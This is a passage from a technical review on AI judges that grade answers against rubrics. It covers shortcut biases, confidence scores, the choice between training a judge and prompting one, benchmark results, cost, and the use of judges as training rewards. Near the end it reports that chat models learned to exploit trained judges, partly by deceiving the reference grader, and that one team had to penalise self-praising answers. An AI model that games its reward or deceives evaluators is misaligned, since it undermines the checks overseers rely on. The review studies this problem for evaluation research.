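Superficial qualities such as length or fluency can mislead judges of chatbot answers. Huang and colleagues tested JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and PROMETHEUS on the four adversarial sets of LLMBar, which pair an answer that follows the instruction with one that only looks better. The trained judges chose correctly between 16.5% and 46.8% of the time, mostly far below the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-4 scored between 64.2% and 76.6%.

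Xu and Gao propose a measure that would suit rubric-conditioned judges too. They first find out which cases a predictor gets right using only the suspected cue, and then check the judge's accuracy on the rest. For a rubric-conditioned judge, the predictor could be a second judge that never sees the rubric. The difference in accuracy between the two is

$$A_{\text{judge}} - A_{\text{predictor}} = G - L$$

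where $G$ is the share of cases that only the judge gets right, and $L$ is the share that only the predictor gets right. Suppose the predictor is right on 80 of 100 kettle replies and the judge on 84. The judge might have gained 4 and lost none, or gained 14 and lost 10. In the first case it got only 4 of the predictor's 20 errors right, so the rubric hardly mattered. In the second it got 14 of them right, so the rubric changed many verdicts, and some for the worse.

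A user who has no labels for a new rubric can't calculate this, but the judge's own probabilities may help to identify unfamiliar cases. Huang and colleagues measure how widely the judge spreads its probability over possible tokens:

$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the judge's output and $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. A low value means the judge is confident. If only two tokens are possible, a 99:1 probability split gives 0.06 and a 60:40 split gives 0.67. One version of the measure subtracts the base model's value to isolate the confidence that comes from training as a judge.

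On SALAD-Bench, Auto-J was right on 82.1% of the more confident half of its verdicts, compared with 72.3% of a random half. When the researchers sent the less confident half to GPT-4, overall accuracy rose to 93.9%. Confidence scores can therefore help identify doubtful verdicts, but they offer little protection against a shortcut, because a judge that has learned the wrong cue can be very confident whenever that cue is present.

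## Is training a judge still worthwhile when a general model can be given the rubric?

When Kim and colleagues trained PROMETHEUS in 2023, its base model couldn't give scores in a consistent format, so training had a lot to fix. Recent open models can usually read a rubric and return a verdict without being trained on grading data. Training a judge is now worthwhile only if the result beats both its own base model and the best general model its user can afford.

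### What training adds to a base model

Anugraha and colleagues trained six base models on the same 14,000 examples. The table gives results for the fully trained models, so some scores differ slightly from those of the lightweight versions in the ablations. Faithfulness scores measure how accurately a model decides whether a news summary is true to its article.

| Base model | RM-Bench before training | RM-Bench after | Share of errors removed | Change on BBH | Change on faithfulness |
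|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.9% | 75.2% | 40% | +21.2 | +10.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.4% | 81.4% | 33% | −0.2 | −6.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0% | 80.6% | 25% | +0.3 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-14B | 76.1% | 82.4% | 26% | +3.6 | −0.7 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 79.3% | 82.5% | 15% | +1.4 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.5% | 84.0% | 14% | +0.3 | −1.7 |

The better a model already was on RM-Bench, the fewer points it gained from training. Training also tended to remove a smaller share of the better models' errors, so having less room to improve can't be the whole explanation. Qwen2.5-7B is the only one of the six models that doesn't normally reason at length, so much of its large gain may come from learning to reason before it answers.

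Training hardly changed the score of the strongest base model, Qwen3-14B, on BBH (91.8% to 92.1%) and made it slightly worse at judging summaries (70.2% to 68.5%). Its gain on RM-Bench came from code (+8.4 points) and maths (+5.8), which made up a large part of the training data. It lost 3.0 points on chat and 1.5 on safety. The training may have slightly harmed judgement of open-ended qualities such as tone, where users most need a rubric.

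*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found a similar pattern in judges that check one criterion at a time. Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's verdicts raised the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 51.8% to 90.2%. Accuracy rose only from 79.0% to 80.8% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and fell from 88.8% to 84.6% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The fall may have occurred because the models were trained on whole rubrics but tested on single criteria.

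Strong base models also need more data before training helps. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained general models without a rubric to predict which of two answers was labelled as preferred in a dataset. With about 37,500 labelled pairs from 17 sources, accuracy rose by 9.2 points for a 4-billion-parameter model, 6.8 for a 9-billion one and 4.9 for a 27-billion one. With only 256 labels per source, the changes were +1.9, −0.3 and +0.2 points.

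Those 256 labels helped more when they were used to fit a small regression instead of to train the model. The judge compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness, and the regression set how much each attribute counted. This added 4.0, 4.1 and 1.7 points, but each pair of answers then takes 174 calls to the judge, one for each attribute in each order.

Training achieves more when the base model is poor at the task and experts supply the labels. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used experts' verdicts to train Llama 4 Maverick to check criteria. The model's F1 against human labels rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after supervised fine-tuning on about 5,000 prompts, then to 0.728 after reinforcement learning on about 14,000. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 0.723 with no training as a judge. The test cases also came from the same collection as the training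 data, which should have favoured the trained judge.

*RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026) shows how much such familiarity can matter. Its judge, also called RubriX, is a version of Qwen3-8B trained to pick the rubric level whose description best matches the answer. On unseen rubrics from the same sources as its training data, RubriX chose the right level 75.4% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a prompted Qwen3-8B. RubriX did worse than the prompted model on BiGGen, a human-scored benchmark with a different style of rubric, where their rank correlations were 0.434 and 0.527. It did at least as well as its base model on the other five human-labelled benchmarks. The prompted model had to answer without reasoning, though, so its scores probably understate what it can do.

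### How well general models check single criteria

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 3,486 cases, each with an instruction, a real model's response and one criterion. Four models first checked every criterion, and the researchers kept only those on which the models disagreed. The same four models then checked the remaining criteria one at a time. If they now agreed, the case went into the easy part of the benchmark. If they still disagreed, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 checked it, and it went into the hard part if those two agreed. The table gives balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%.

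| Judge | Easy part | Hard part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.18% | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.74% | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 84.41% | 55.97% |
| o3-mini | 87.17% | 70.24% |
| GPT-5.1 | not reported | 72.28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.55% | 75.89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not reported | 83.04% |
| o3 | not reported | 84.81% |

GPT-4o scores close to chance on the hard part, which matters because many benchmarks use it as their judge. But the hard part contains only cases that four capable models had disagreed about twice, so GPT-4o's error rate on ordinary criteria should be much lower.

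The highest scores are also hard to interpret. o3's score of 84.81% partly measures agreement with itself, because o3 helped set the hard labels. On a separate set of disputed cases with human labels, o3 was right 79.9% of the time. In a sample of 160 cases, people agreed with the benchmark's own labels 85% of the time. If the hard labels are about that accurate, a judge that always agreed with people would score only about 85%, so the benchmark can't reliably rank judges near that level.

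*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels for all 2,458 cases of its benchmark, RuVerBench. The benchmark covers research reports, averaging 7,100 tokens, and records of coding agents at work, averaging 49,400. The scores are again balanced accuracy.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |
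| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The best general models were about as accurate as the annotators, even though the final labels came from human verdicts, which probably gave the annotators an advantage. The researchers had also removed about 6% of the original criteria because they were ambiguous, so a user's own rubric may cause more errors.

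The results for small models are more relevant to the decision whether to train. On research reports, Qwen3.5-9B was within 7 points of the best judge and 36 points ahead of Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model of similar size. Neither small model was trained as a judge, so moving to a newer base model can help more than training an old one. On coding records, Qwen3.5-9B was 18 points behind GPT-5.4, which leaves room for training to help. But a judge trained on short answers may not learn to find evidence scattered across 49,000 tokens.

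Changing the instructions can matter as much as training. On a fifth of the coding cases, a stricter prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Asking about four or five criteria in one call lowered every tested model's score on coding records, often by more than 10 points. Majority voting helped, and most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes.

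A limited search found no trained judge tested on either benchmark. The nearest evidence isn't encouraging. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that several specialised judges given custom criteria did worse on average than Qwen2.5-7B with a basic prompt. *JudgePanel* found that earlier specialised judges didn't consistently beat general models on four benchmarks, although its own trained judge did. In *SLMJury* (2026), Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model with no training as a judge, agreed with reference verdicts almost 90% of the time across eight benchmarks.

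These two benchmarks cover models only up to the first half of 2026. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* tested the newer GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models on 24 exam questions, without human graders. The two cheapest judges agreed with each other at least as well as the two most expensive. Removing the rubric's criteria but keeping the official answer did not measurably change agreement between judges, while removing both lowered it from 0.880 to 0.628, where 1 is perfect. Training may therefore improve little on a cheap general model for questions with an official answer.

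### Privacy, fixed versions and probabilities

Some common arguments for training a judge only support running an open model on one's own machines. A shop that doesn't want to send customers' messages to an outside company can run an open model that hasn't been trained as a judge. Running the model locally also prevents a provider from changing the judge without warning.

A hosted model can still be very consistent while its version stays the same. *Rubricon* (2026) compared four prompted models with expert labels on over 3,400 cases, and GPT-5 mini did best. Its verdicts agreed across eight runs on 97.2% of criteria.

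A trained judge also goes out of date as the models it grades improve, as Singh and colleagues found with maths answers. A judge trained on older answers and then on newer ones balanced performance on the two better than a judge trained on either kind alone. A developer who trains a judge should therefore plan to retrain it.

Open models also provide token probabilities without training, but these may be poor guides to the verdict. Here a small amount of training can help a great deal. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* left the model unchanged and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on its internal activations:

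$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers inside the model after it has read the answer and the criterion, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer meets the criterion. The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are learned from labelled examples. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model on science rubrics, using the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" gave an F1 of 0.449, averaged over met and unmet criteria. The probe reached 0.835, or 0.805 when trained on only 100 questions (about 1,500 criterion labels). The labels came from GPT-4o, so these scores measure how well a cheaper judge reproduces GPT-4o's judgments.

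RubriX also returns probabilities without writing any text. It compares an embedding of the answer with one for each level of the rubric, and turns the similarities $c_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{100\,c_k}}{\sum_j e^{100\,c_j}}$$

If a rubric has two levels with similarities of 0.52 and 0.50, their probabilities are 88% and 12%, so a tiny difference in similarity can look like high confidence. The paper doesn't report ECE.

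### Cost, and judges as training rewards

RubriX can store the embeddings of the levels and reuse them for every answer. With five levels of 3,000 tokens each, it took about 28 milliseconds per verdict, while prompted Qwen3-8B took 516. With levels of 10 tokens, the prompted model took only 32 milliseconds, so RubriX would save almost no time on a short rubric like the one for the kettle reply. This method also reduces accuracy, because the model processes the answer and the level descriptions separately, which makes it harder to check a specific fact.

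Speed matters most when the judge supplies rewards for training another model, because the judge has to grade every attempt. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 32 GPUs to run the judge, as many as it used to train the chat model. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to imitate a 32-billion-parameter one, partly to reduce the compute needed for this grading.

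When the probe supplied the rewards, the trained model's score on science rubrics rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With a prompted 8-billion-parameter judge, the score reached 0.594. Judging took 10.7 times as long with the prompted judge as with the probe, but the complete run took only 1.26 times as long because judging was a small part of the work. GPT-4o's labels for the probe cost about $2.43.

Greater accuracy didn't always make a judge more useful as a reward. A probe on the 8-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4o's labels better than the small one did, yet the model trained with it scored only 0.506, probably because the probe gave many answers nearly the same extreme score, leaving reinforcement learning few differences to learn from. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) likewise found that finer scales often improved training without consistently making judges more accurate.

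Models can still learn to exploit a trained judge. Liu and colleagues trained small judges to agree with gpt-oss-120b, which substantially raised their agreement. They then used the judges to reward chat models during training. When the judges didn't reason, the chat models got higher and higher rewards, but the scores gpt-oss-120b gave them fell. When the judges reasoned, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, but partly because the chat models had learned to deceive it, and the same trick worked on GPT-4.1. Another team, He and colleagues, found their trained judge harder to exploit than its base model, but they give only examples as evidence. They also had to add a criterion against answers that praise themselves.

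### When to train and when to prompt

A strong general model is the better starting point when rubrics change often, the material is long or the user has few labels. If privacy or a fixed version matters most, a recent open model that hasn't been trained as a judge is a sensible first choice, especially for short answers. Training makes sense when a judge will apply similar rubrics for a long time, good labels are available and the base model clearly falls short when tested against them.

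It also has to pay for itself. If labelling, training and testing cost $F$, and each verdict costs $c_g$ with the general model and $c_t$ with the trained one, training breaks even after

$$N = \frac{F}{c_g - c_t}$$

verdicts. Suppose it costs $5,000 and saves a tenth of a cent per verdict, so that $N$ is 5 million. A shop that checks 1,000 replies a day against five criteria would need 1,000 days to recover the money, and the judge would probably need retraining before then. A laboratory that uses the judge as a reward might need that many verdicts within weeks.

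Before paying for training, a user can try the base model with the rubric, a few different prompts and some labelled cases. Checking whether a trained version is really better takes more labels than one might expect. If only the trained judge is right on a share $G$ of $n$ cases, and only the base model is right on a share $L$, the gain is $G - L$, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{G + L - (G - L)^2}{n}}$$

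If $G$ is 10% and $L$ is 5%, the gain is 5 points. With 200 cases, the margin of error is 5.3 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. With 600 cases, the margin falls to 3.1 points.
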